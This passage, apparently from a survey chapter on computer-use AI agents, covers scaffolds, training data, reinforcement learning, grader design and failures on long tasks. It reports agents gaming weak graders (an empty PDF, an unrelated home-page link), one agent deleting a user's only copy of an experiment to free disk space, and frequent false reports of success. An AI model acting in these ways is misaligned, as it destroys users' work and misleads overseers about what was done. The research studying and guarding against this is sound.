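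3. At each step, the model proposes an action from the plan and revises it to fit the page. "Click on the email from Bob" becomes a click on one particular heading in the HTML.
4. If the program that operates the browser can't execute the action, the model rewrites it, up to three times.

On 55 tasks from MiniWoB++, Kim and colleagues' agent did better than every earlier system except CC-Net, which had an average of about 23,000 demonstrations per task. It beat CC-Net by 6% when CC-Net did not have its ready-made list of strings to type. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kim and colleagues' agent clicked on named page elements and so never had to find a button in a picture, and the researchers left out some tasks whose HTML was too long for the model.

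Without the rewriting in the last step, the success rate on the simplest tasks fell by 60%, presumably because the model often chose the right action but wrote the command in a form the browser program could not use. The agent did poorly on tasks that require planning ahead, such as tic-tac-toe, and on counting shapes, which is hard to do from HTML.

It is less clear whether a model can reliably criticise itself. Kim and colleagues also tried the method on eight sets of reasoning questions, where it raised accuracy on school mathematics from 78% to 85%. But in that experiment the program stopped asking for criticism as soon as the answer matched the correct one. Without this help, the model often found fault with correct answers, and the method failed to improve accuracy on half of the tests and lowered it on the others. An agent doing a task for a user has no answer key, but the next screen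 often shows whether an action worked, and later scaffolds make heavy use of it.

### Scaffolds with many parts, and with fewer

Cradle, the system with which Tan and colleagues pursued general computer control, divides the work into six modules, most of which call GPT-4o separately:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Extracts text and objects from a video of the last action |
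| Self-reflection | Judges whether the action worked and, if it failed, why |
| Task inference | Picks the most urgent task at this moment |
| Skill curation | Finds, writes or updates short programs that press keys and move the mouse |
| Action planning | Chooses among these skills and fills in details, such as how long to hold a key |
| Memory | Stores the skills, recent events and summaries of older ones |

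Growing a parsnip in the farming game *Stardew Valley* shows what Cradle's modules are for. The player has to water the seed for four days and then harvest the plant. Cradle managed this in four runs out of five. Simpler scaffolds without task inference or summaries sometimes got the seed to sprout but never harvested it, because GPT-4o could not recognise a ripe parsnip. Cradle didn't need to recognise one because it had a record of how many days it had watered the plant.

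The modules helped much less on office software. Cradle completed 7.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, compared with 5.0% for GPT-4o without them. That is about ten more tasks out of 369. Eight of the ten were in professional software, where Tan and colleagues credit the reflection module with recognising impossible tasks. The modules could prompt GPT-4o to check its work, but it was so poor at finding buttons that the check often came too late to help.

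Surfer 2 (Andreux and colleagues, October 2025) used much better models. Its Navigator model chooses the next action and describes the target in words, such as "blue submit button". A second model, trained for grounding, turns that description into coordinates. Before the Navigator finishes, a Validator checks the latest screenshots and the proposed answer. If it finds a problem, the Navigator receives the criticism and continues. An optional planner can split a long task into parts. The Validator caught 15 to 20% of errors before they spread, but small differences in prompt wording changed accuracy by 5 to 10%, and the planner could cost $1 to $5 per complex task.

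With its planner switched off and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its Navigator, Surfer 2 completed 60.1% of OSWorld's tasks. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own at 62.9%. The two figures come from different test set-ups, so the small gap means little. Still, most of the progress since Cradle evidently came from the model rather than the scaffold.

Sometimes removing a part of the scaffold helps. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, started from an agent in which a manager model set goals for a worker model. They removed the manager, and then let the worker hand jobs such as bulk edits to a model that writes code. GPT-5 supplied the intelligence throughout:

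| Version | OSWorld completion rate | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, with a manager | 48.8% | 74 | 2,367 s |
| Without the manager | 57.9% | 41 | 1,133 s |
| Agent S3, with code added | 62.6% | 35 | 891 s |

They say that current models can keep track of a short plan and that goals set in advance tend to become outdated. Tan and colleagues had similarly written in 2024 that better models might let them merge some or all of Cradle's six modules. *OpenGCUA* (2026), an open project that takes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its leading example, plans to go further by training the model itself to make decisions that the scaffold now makes.

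### Running the agent ten times

The same agent often succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Surfer 2 succeeded on 60.1% of tasks in a single attempt. If all tasks were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 99.99% of them. The actual figure was 77.0%, because the tasks vary in difficulty. Surfer 2 failed all ten attempts on nearly a quarter of them, and more attempts of the same kind would probably have added little.

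Even 77% is a ceiling, since the user needs one result and somebody has to pick it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built a system called Behavior Judge to do the picking:

1. The agent attempts the task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the same virtual machine.
2. For every action, a model compares the screenshots before and after, with the click marked and the area around the pointer enlarged, and writes down what changed.
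3. A judging model receives these accounts from all the runs, together with the first and last screenshots, and picks the best run in a single multiple-choice question.

Using ten runs raised GPT-5's score on OSWorld from 62.6% to 69.9%. Five runs each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.6%, about the same as the human score of 72.4%. Combining the two models helps because they fail on different tasks.

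The method depends on comparing the runs with one another. Comparison raised GPT-5 Mini's score to 60.2%, from an average of 49.8% for a single run. When the researchers instead had a judge rate each run separately and took the one with the highest rating, the score was only 50.4%.

The judge still sometimes picks a failed run when another run succeeded. In an experiment with four GPT-5 runs per task, at least one run succeeded on 74.7% of the tasks, but the run the judge chose succeeded on only 66.5%. It sometimes missed small details, such as a minus sign. A run that solves the task with one piece of code leaves only a short account, and the judge sometimes chose a run with a long list of clicks instead, even though those clicks had overwritten correct work.

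Each run cost about 72 cents and took a quarter of an hour, so ten runs cost more than seven dollars, not counting the cost of judging them. A more basic problem outside the laboratory is that the runs would all act on the same mailbox, even if each virtual machine had its own copy of files such as spreadsheets. If the task were to send an email, the recipient would get it ten times.

### Recording people and their reasons

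Prompts and scaffolds draw on what a model has already learned. To add new knowledge, developers returned to behavioural cloning, this time starting from a pretrained model.

*OpenCUA* collected 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, through a recorder that people installed on their own computers. A single task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard events, so a program merges key presses into strings of text and drops most of the mouse's path. The program also pairs each click with a screenshot from just before the mouse began to move. In a screenshot taken at the instant of the click, the pointer would already be on the right button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

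Cloning from these recordings alone gave a completion rate of 4.4% on OSWorld. The researchers concluded that the training data needed reasons as well as actions, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write them. For each step, Claude compares the screenshots before and after, judges whether the action was right, and writes a short monologue covering what is on the screen, what has happened so far and why the next action makes sense. Training skips the wrong actions, but the monologue for a later step can point out the mistake and explain the correction, which gives the model examples of recovery. The largest OpenCUA model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 45.0% on a revised version of OSWorld. The reasons don't explain the whole rise from 4.4%, because the researchers also changed the mix of training data and how much history the model receives, and used larger models.

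ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different way of getting the reasons. In a pilot study, people who were asked to explain their recorded actions afterwards could hardly ever reconstruct what they had been thinking. ByteDance then had them think aloud while they worked, used speech recognition to transcribe what they said, and had a language model tidy up the text. Some of these people were experts, and others were novices who had to experiment or search the web to complete unfamiliar tasks. The novices' recordings show how people cope with a program they don't know. OpenCUA's results suggest that invented reasons can be useful too, but nobody seems to have trained the same model on both kinds to find out which works better.

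ByteDance also found a practical version of DAgger, the method in which an expert labels the situations that the agent itself gets into. The current model proposes its next action along with its reasoning, and a person watching the live session accepts or replaces the proposal. After each round of training, the new model produces more attempts. The good ones go into the fine-tuning set and the poor ones into an earlier, broader stage of training.

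### Inferring actions from video

People have posted a huge number of videos in which they show how to use software. A video contains the observations but usually no record of the clicks and key presses, which is a problem for cloning. One solution is to train a second model $g$ on recordings where the actions are known, and have it guess the missing ones:

$$\hat{a}_t = g(o_t, o_{t+1})$$

Guessing the action is much easier than choosing one, because $g$ also receives the screen that came after the action. If the File menu is closed in the first frame and open in the second, somebody probably clicked on "File". An agent can then learn by cloning the guessed actions $\hat{a}_t$. OpenAI used this approach for Minecraft in its 2022 project Video PreTraining. For ordinary software, Liu and colleagues list AgentTrek, TongUI and Video2GUI among the systems that turn tutorials into trajectories.

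Videos of office software are hard to learn from because a keyboard shortcut is visible only through its effect, and a presenter may cut out the dull parts, leaving several actions missing between one frame and the next. UI-TARS-2 uses instructional videos and written tutorials in its broad early stage of training. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, public material of this kind runs out quickly, covers Chinese software poorly, and mostly shows what to do without the reasons.

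### Practice on thousands of machines

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent mainly by letting it practise. The Decoder reports that the team worked backwards from intended uses to assemble sets of difficult tasks, which were tiny compared with the pretraining data. The team gave the model tools but did not tell it when to use each one. According to Edward Sun, the team could train the model to do better at any task whose results it could grade. The agent practised on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. Casey Chu guessed that training used 100,000 times the computation of 2017, and the number of machines makes a very large increase plausible.

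OpenAI has published few details, so UI-TARS-2 is a better place to see what practice adds. ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines with Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and had the model practise mainly on tasks in a web browser:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
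| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 64.6% | 73.3% |

The gains on desktops and phones are encouraging because the model had barely practised on either. Its earlier training had included both, though, so practice may have sharpened skills it already had. As training went on, the model also wrote less before each action and needed fewer steps to finish its general web tasks. ByteDance attributes this to agents in a GUI learning more from trying things than from long deliberation.

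### Tasks and graders written by models

Practice on this scale uses up tasks quickly, and each task needs a starting state and a test of success. Writing these by hand is slow. Lv and colleagues had language models write them in three roles:

1. A proposer reads documentation about a program, explores it in a live container, and writes an instruction together with a short program that checks the final state.
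2. A judge reads both, and decides whether the instruction is clear and the check makes sense.
3. A checker tries the task out in the container, to find out whether the goal is reachable and whether the check responds correctly.

If either reviewer objects, the proposer revises the task. More than a hundred of these workers, running in parallel, produced over 24,000 tasks. The researchers kept nearly 3,000 for reinforcement learning.

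Most of the rest would have taught the model little, because of how the training works. The agent attempts each task several times, and an action becomes more likely if its attempt did better than the average of the group. In its simplest form, the signal from attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the effort is wasted. With eight attempts and a success rate of $p$, the chance of a mixed result is

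$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% for a task the agent completes half the time, but only 15% for one it completes 2% of the time. Lv and colleagues therefore favour tasks of middling difficulty. They keep a running estimate $\hat{p}$ of the success rate on each task and choose most of the tasks in proportion to

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{p}-0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

A task with a 50% success rate is about 3.6 times as likely to come up as one at 10% or 90%. If the agent fails a task, the system finds the step where the agent first went wrong and turns parts of the task into easier ones. If the agent succeeds at several similar tasks, the system combines them into a harder one.

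This training raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 41.8% to 68.7% on OSWorld. The final score was only 63.7% when tasks were chosen uniformly, and 64.6% without the tasks made by splitting and joining.

Giving the agent only its most recent screenshots during training made each training step 2.8 times as fast. The number of screenshots also affected how well it did when Lv and colleagues asked it to save every open blog article as a PDF named after its title. With five screenshots, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts. With one, it lost track of the names, and with eight or more, it got stuck repeating itself.

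### When a grader accepts the wrong thing

Suppose an agent must export a spreadsheet as budget.pdf, and the grader only checks that a file with that name exists. The agent can pass by creating an empty file. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, whether or not they do what the user wanted. Creating an empty file takes fewer steps than exporting a real one, so the agent may well learn to do that instead. Its training score would then rise while it became less useful. In experiments by Vattikonda and colleagues, office agents similarly earned a reward by adding a link to their home page instead of doing the intended work.

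Graders written by models are not perfect. Experts who checked a sample of attempts agreed with Lv and colleagues' graders in 82.5% of cases. ByteDance had no exact test for its general web tasks, so UI-TARS-2 graded its own attempts from the text of the run and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, its grading scored 83.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both false alarms and misses. Many of its errors were failed attempts that it graded as successes.

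Training still worked, and ByteDance staff who looked through the rewards found no substantial cheating. The company argues that even a failed attempt contains many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake does more good than harm. This argument is plausible for scattered errors but less reassuring for an error the agent can trigger on purpose, since the agent would then get the reward every time and training would strengthen that behaviour. Better evidence against cheating is that scores also rose on OSWorld, whose graders are separate programs written by people. An agent that had only learned to fool its own grader would not have improved there.

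Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, close off one easy route when they collect training examples. Their check $\kappa$ returns 1 if the goal holds in a given state and 0 if it doesn't, and they keep an attempt only if

$$\kappa(s_0) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(s_T) = 1$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s_T$ the final one. This excludes tasks that are already done at the start, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing. It would not catch the empty PDF. For that, the check itself has to be right, and here the researchers don't let a language model write it. They derive it from the request that the right control sends to the website's server, or from data changes on which two trial runs agree.

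Their work also shows that tests can overstate a grader's accuracy. The rule-based graders for their complete tasks were right 98.9% of the time on human demonstrations and on empty or truncated copies of them. On the messier attempts of real agents, people judged the same graders right only 88.9% of the time.

### Learning a program by exploring it

Specialised software is harder to train for, because few people can demonstrate it and models have seen little of it. OS-Wizard, the October 2026 system in which Liu and colleagues combined clicks with commands, makes its own demonstrations by exploring:

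1. From the program's opening screen, a model tries ten different actions, and then ten more from each of the resulting screens.
2. The system saves a snapshot of the virtual machine at the most promising states, favouring those near the start and those where the screen has just changed a lot. It can then return to them without repeating every earlier action.
3. For each state two steps in, it looks up five relevant tutorials. Several workers explore further from there, with fewer branches at each level.
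4. When a path stops branching, a model reads the tutorials, makes up a task that fits what the path has done so far, and tries to finish it.
5. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the result. The system throws away paths that reach 16 steps without finishing.

Without the tutorials, 76% of the paths in an algebra program and a mapping program ran out of steps. The exploration, along with simpler runs that attempt one task from start to finish, produced 10,919 trajectories of about five steps each.

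Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on this material and tested it on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software such as molecule viewers and mapping tools. Its completion rate rose from 5.9% to 64.1%, above the 59.8% they report for people. With only 10,000 training steps, it reached 36.5%, while an equal amount of data from two earlier automatic methods gave 13.0% and 18.9%. A much smaller model trained on the full collection scored 46.6%, ahead of the 42.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped to collect the data. The small model learned only from attempts that had succeeded with tutorials available, which helps explain its higher score.

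The starting figure of 5.9% probably makes the gain look bigger than it is. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, scored 42.0% without any of this training. Lv and colleagues listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.7% on the same benchmark, but Liu and colleagues measured its successor, Opus 4.8, at 27.8%. A newer model is unlikely to be half as good at science software, so the way each team connected the models to the programs must have made a large difference. Some of what Qwen3.5 learned may have been how to use that connection.

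### Programs the agent has never used

OS-Wizard collected its data in the same scientific programs that ScienceBoard tests, and Lv and colleagues generated tasks for all ten of OSWorld's application areas before testing on OSWorld. Both tests therefore gave the agents new tasks in familiar programs. The results are good evidence that an agent can prepare itself for a program if it gets a copy to practise on and some documentation, but weak evidence about how well it would handle a program it opens for the first time.

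Liu and colleagues tested their model on the ordinary desktop software in OSWorld, where its score rose from 39.1% to 42.9%, a much smaller gain than on ScienceBoard. Nearly a third of its training data came from general-purpose applications, so even this isn't a clean test of transfer.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues built 65 imitation websites, such as shops and map services, and kept 13 of them out of training. They also divided web use into 37 basic interactions. All ten open models they tested were weakest at dragging and similar gestures, with an average success rate of 12.4%, compared with 38.0% for the next weakest group of interactions. Ordinary training data contains very little dragging, which probably explains the gap.

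They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,128 short examples of single interactions, at a cost of about four cents each. On the 13 unfamiliar sites, its success rate on single interactions rose by 24.9 percentage points. So an agent that has learned to use a slider on one site can largely use it on another. This did not automatically make it better at complete tasks, however, since it had only practised short ones. The researchers added an untrained copy of the same model as a planner, to break each task into the interactions that the trained copy had practised:

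| Test | Gain with planner and trained model |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar imitation websites | 19.4 points |
| WebArena-Lite | 9.3 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 16.1 points |
| WebVoyager | 20.0 points |

Other people built the last three benchmarks, and two of the three use real websites, so the gains don't come only from familiarity with a style that the 65 imitations share.

The planner also suggests that the kind of component Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed can be useful for some models. GPT-5 could plan without one, but a four-billion-parameter model trained on short exercises needed help.

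Practice with sliders, menus and search boxes carries over to new software because they work in much the same way everywhere. An agent still has to find commands specific to one program, such as the one that displays hydrogen bonds in a molecule viewer, in the manual or by trial and error. Trial and error often failed in OS-Wizard's runs without tutorials.

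## Getting an agent through a long task

An agent that can find the right button in an unfamiliar program may still fail to finish a long task. The original OSWorld tasks took agents about 30 actions each. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* took Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 318 actions, and the median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

### How small errors add up

Suppose every step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the task. The chance of finishing a task of $N$ steps is then $p^N$:

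| Reliability per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

To finish nine out of ten 318-step tasks, an agent could afford only about one error in 3,000 steps.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to working time. If an agent fails at a constant rate and has a 50% chance of getting through one day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work. The evidence for a constant failure rate was only suggestive, so the paper offers it as a baseline for judging real agents.

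Real agents depart from the baseline in both directions. Errors come in clusters, because one misunderstanding can spoil many later steps. An agent that misreads which account code covers air fares will enter every flight under the wrong code, however accurately it clicks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this clustering in runs where agents typed commands in a terminal. The next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one.

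But agents can also repair errors, and some errors turn out not to matter. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) chained together 20 tasks that agents did through APIs. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them separately, so the formula predicts $0.949^{20}$, or about 35%, for the whole chain. It actually passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading covers only the final result and the earlier results that later tasks depend on.

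*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds repair to the model. At each step, a run that is on track picks up an error with probability $q$. A run that contains an error gets back on track with probability $r$ or fails for good with probability $b$. The chance that an error eventually proves fatal is therefore

$$\frac{b}{b+r}$$

The paper uses $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$ as illustrations, not measurements. With those values, the outcome depends heavily on repair:

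| Chance of repair per step | Errors that prove fatal | Runs not yet lost after 100 steps | After 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 3 | 44% | 6% |
| 50% | 1 in 11 | 77% | 44% |

The rate of new errors is the same in every row, so an agent that catches its errors soon enough can become far more reliable on long tasks without getting better at single steps.

### Completion by task length

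*OSWorld 2.0* had two people estimate how long each task would take a skilled user. These are the shares of tasks that four models completed in full:

| Time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
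| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the four completed any of the 17 longest tasks. With so few tasks, a model with a true success rate of 10% would still have a 17% chance of scoring zero, so the last row shows that success was rare but doesn't prove it was impossible. Newer models have since raised the overall completion rate.

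Length explains only part of the difficulty, because the best model failed even the shortest tasks three times out of four. Of the tasks that people can do in under half an hour, 44% had an average partial score below 0.3 across five models. Some of these tasks include steps that are quick for a person but hard for an agent, such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video by eye.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

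In the expense-claim task from *OSWorld 2.0*, the user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and hotels. The agent has to follow a policy document, using receipts in a mailbox and charges in a bank account. It also has to handle missing employee details and an email that arrives midway, and ask the user a question.

These are some stages of one recorded attempt:

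| Step | Where | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Policy document | Read the account codes and the rules for attachments |
| 97 | Mailbox | Opened a receipt for three nights in San Diego |
| 102 | Mailbox | Opened a receipt for four nights in Menlo Park |
| 139 | Expense system | Opened an earlier claim to find the employee number and cost centre |
| 249 | Bank account | Filtered the charges and found two flights and two stays |
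| 274 | Terminal | Ran a script that built three documents of evidence |
| 290 | Expense system | Filled in the first page of the new claim |
| 492 | Expense system | Submitted the claim |

The agent scored 0.76 out of 1 on an expense claim. It made mistakes about the location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments, so an accounts office would probably have sent the claim back.

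To see how often such problems occur, the benchmark's researchers had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in 108 attempts by each of four models, and people then verified the labels. One attempt can have several:

| Behaviour (number of attempts out of 108) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the plan or goal | 52 | 58 | 45 | 88 |
| Repeated recovery attempts without progress | 61 | 98 | 88 | 103 |
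| Stopped too early or wrongly reported success | 90 | 86 | 84 | 81 |
| Ran out of steps or time | 1 | 26 | 13 | 34 |

### Planning

An agent can't fill in the expense form correctly until it has read the policy, which gives each kind of expense its own code (10120 for conference air fares and 10148 for living costs). It should therefore plan to collect the codes, receipts and employee number before it starts the form.

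Planning failures can be hard to spot in a trajectory, because every click may land where the agent intended. The signs are an action that contradicts the instruction, a search for a feature the program doesn't have, or a return to an approach that has already failed. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, the first mistake was most often an error of reasoning or planning. Invalid commands were more common overall, but they mostly resulted from a mistake the agent had made several steps earlier.

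A plan can also fail because it starts from false assumptions about the computer. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), a Huawei team's scaffold inspects the machine before the agent changes anything, comparing the task with the installed software and the files the user named. The scaffold can end a task as impossible only if it has evidence.

### Memory

At step 290, the agent still needed the account codes it had read at step 9. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent, which discards its oldest ten screenshots whenever it holds twenty, would have lost the screenshot of that page by about step 20. After that, it could have used the codes only if it had written them down or reopened the policy.

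When an agent's memory fails, it often repeats work, such as reopening a document it has already read. The failure is more harmful when the agent enters a value in the final form that differs from the one on the receipt, although nothing in between gave it a reason to change the value. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the lost details in the expense claim to this kind of drift.

Newer scaffolds are more selective about what they keep. The one in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) stores the full record separately and gives the model recent screens, a summary of earlier progress and a list of facts the agent has chosen to save. But a summary can omit something the agent still needs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that compression may drop a safety rule because the rule doesn't come up again in the task until the agent breaks it.

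Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026), in *Pack Light, CarryOn*, tested a different way of compressing the history. Once an agent has put images into a presentation, the file itself records that work, so the model doesn't need the history of every click. Their system, CarryOn, works as follows:

1. A model looks for progress that the agent can reuse, such as a saved file, a finding or a half-completed form.
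2. The system gathers the evidence for it. For a file, it can check that the file exists, has changed and isn't empty.
3. The model writes a short record of what exists, where it is and when the agent can rely on it. It separately lists unfinished work and the rules that still apply.
4. These notes replace the older history, and new interactions accumulate in full until the next round.

On 40 tasks from *OSWorld 2.0*, all with Opus 4.7, the results were:

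| Method | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 22.5% | 50.3% |
| Recent messages only | 15.0% | 37.4% |
| Ordinary summary of earlier history | 15.0% | 44.9% |
| Summary following CarryOn's principles | 20.0% | 50.9% |
| CarryOn | 22.5% | 55.9% |

Simple compression did harm. Hiding the list of unfinished work and rules from the agent lowered CarryOn's partial score to 44.0%. Hiding the records of existing work instead lowered the score to 44.6% and made the agent call its model 24% more often, presumably because it had to recover or redo earlier results.

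Across all 108 tasks, CarryOn raised completion from 15.7% to 19.4%, or about four more tasks, and the partial score from 43.9% to 49.7%. The gain in partial score may be partly luck, since *OSWorld 2.0* had measured 49.1% for Opus 4.7 without CarryOn. More convincingly, CarryOn used less than half as many tokens (the units of text and image that a model processes) with no sign of worse results.

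### Noticing changes

The published account of the expense claim doesn't show how the agent dealt with the new email, but the task of adding approved purchases to a workbook illustrates the problem. As the agent works, notifications of a manager's messages appear in the corner of the screen. In one message, the manager makes an exception for a camera, and in another, the manager raises the hardware spending limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier.

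The agent has to open each message, work out which rows it affects, and change rows it has already finished. When it fails, the notification is usually visible in a screenshot, but the agent continues without acting on it. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it recorded purchases the manager had rejected and missed a late approval.

*OSWorld 2.0* lists changing requirements among the things agents handle worst, but its scores only weakly support this. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks of this kind, a higher rate than they achieved overall, although their partial scores were slightly below average.

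### Checking the result

The receipt for Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for four nights, $260.61 for service and $247.38 for tax, followed by the total of $2,353.99. An agent that copied the first figure would claim $507.99 too little, and the form would accept it. Comparing the claim with the bank charge would reveal the error.

A missing check is easy to recognise in a trajectory because the agent submits or saves its work and reports success without opening the result. Stopping too early was far more common than running out of time. GPT-5.5 stopped too early in 90 of its 108 attempts and ran out of steps or time in only one, so a larger step limit would hardly have helped it. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed runs in software engineering and terminal work ended on a step that looked correct on its own.

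One remedy is a separate verifier that collects its own evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn the task into a list of requirements and then check any unresolved ones through the screen or with code. For the expense claim, it might open the submitted report and look inside each attachment. The verifier agreed with reference labels more often than the comparison methods did, and was better at rejecting false reports of success.

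*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) uses the same verifier during an agent's development and deployment. The verifier gives the agent hints, supplies rewards and corrected actions in training, and decides whether the agent may stop. The paper also cites an earlier verifier that, by examining the computer without changing anything, raised accuracy from 84.7% to 92.9% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld.

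### Repair

Checking its work helps an agent only if it then fixes the errors it finds. In *OSWorld 2.0*, recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of every model's actions. For Opus 4.7, recovery made up under 2% and repair about 3%.

These agents left most tasks unfinished, so the low share probably doesn't mean they had few mistakes to repair. Opus 4.7 made unproductive recovery attempts in 98 of its 108 runs, often repeating something that hadn't worked.

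Rahman and colleagues found that an agent's success after a mistake depended heavily on the feedback it got from the software. Agents repairing program code overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests showed them that something was wrong. Agents doing general terminal work usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Clicks usually give less feedback than commands, so the Huawei scaffold reports what each action actually did and returns a new picture of the window.

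Finding the original mistake is difficult even with the whole record available. The best of six leading models located it in fewer than a third of the failed runs. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained a small model called Scout on runs in which people had labelled every step. Most steps are correct, so a model could score well on average by approving everything. To prevent this, the reward on a failed run multiplies two numbers:

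$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

Here $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout recognises as correct, and $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps that it catches. The term $v$ is 1 if Scout's verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. Approving every step makes $R_i$ zero, so it earns nothing.

When Scout picked the best of five runs on each of 89 terminal tasks, the success rate rose to 90.2%, from 81.8% for a single run. The gain was smaller on software engineering tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0%. This is good evidence that the verifier works, but the experiment discarded bad runs instead of repairing them.

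An agent can also do damage when it tries to fix a problem. One agent in the same study ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the benchmark counted the task as solved.

### Asking the user

Sometimes an agent needs information that isn't on the computer. In a visa application task from *OSWorld 2.0*, a bank certificate shows $12,000, but the applicant needs $18,000. Opus 4.7 filled in all nine questionnaires, stopped before signing and asked for a new certificate. A simulated user, played by another model with limited information, supplied one. The agent then noticed that the new file was in a hidden folder under a random name and had the same account number and dates as the old one. It asked about this before continuing.

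Weaker agents submitted the application without the evidence. The failure is clear from a trajectory when the agent views the conflicting figures and continues without asking anything. It is harder to judge when the agent never looked for the second figure, because the failure then began with the search.

Only six tasks tested this ability. Opus 4.7 had a higher partial score on them than GPT-5.5 (52.0% against 43.1%), but each model completed only one. An agent could also ask too often. If it asks about every receipt, it saves the user little work over filing the claim themselves.

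### Finding the cause of a failure

A low score on a task with a surprise email doesn't prove that the email caused the failure. The agent may have gone wrong before the email arrived. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore has separate labels for each challenge in a task:

- "Handled" means that the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, even if it later failed the task.
- "Blocked" means that the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
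- "Untested" means that the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason or found a way around it.

GPT-5.5 passed a task involving a fast-moving browser game by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so its ability to play the game from screenshots remains untested.

The raw scores only partly support *OSWorld 2.0*'s conclusion that agents are weakest on hidden state. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on tasks with unstated information and 43.9% on tasks that need visual precision. GPT-5.5 did worse on tasks with unstated information, scoring 47.3% on them and 51.2% on tasks that need visual precision.

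Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the earliest error that made each attempt fail. They began with 150 recorded failures from five older benchmarks and set aside those that were wrongly scored or unclear. This left 122 genuine failures:

| Stage | Failures | Specific causes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 43 | 20 planning loops, 18 departures from the instruction, 5 plans that relied on a nonexistent feature |
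| Execution | 17 | 9 wrong locations or controls, 6 wrong tool inputs, 2 losses of earlier information |
| Verification | 48 | 36 repetitions of an action that had no effect, 8 early stops, 4 missed or incorrect checks |
| Other | 6 | Outside the three stages |
| Ambiguous | 8 | Not enough evidence to choose a stage |

So clicking in the wrong place caused few of the failures. Memory loss caused even fewer, but these tasks were much shorter than the expense claim, so the agents had less to remember.

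The exact split between planning and verification failures is uncertain because the two models that labelled the attempts agreed only moderately on the causes. Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent can't think of another approach, and as a verification failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action did nothing. The two kinds of repetition together account for 56 of the 122 failures, regardless of how they are divided.

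In one attempt, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues point out that a simple program could flag such cases by checking for repeated actions that don't change the screen. The program would have to allow for pages that are still loading, and they have not yet tested its accuracy.

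## Measuring whether an agent works

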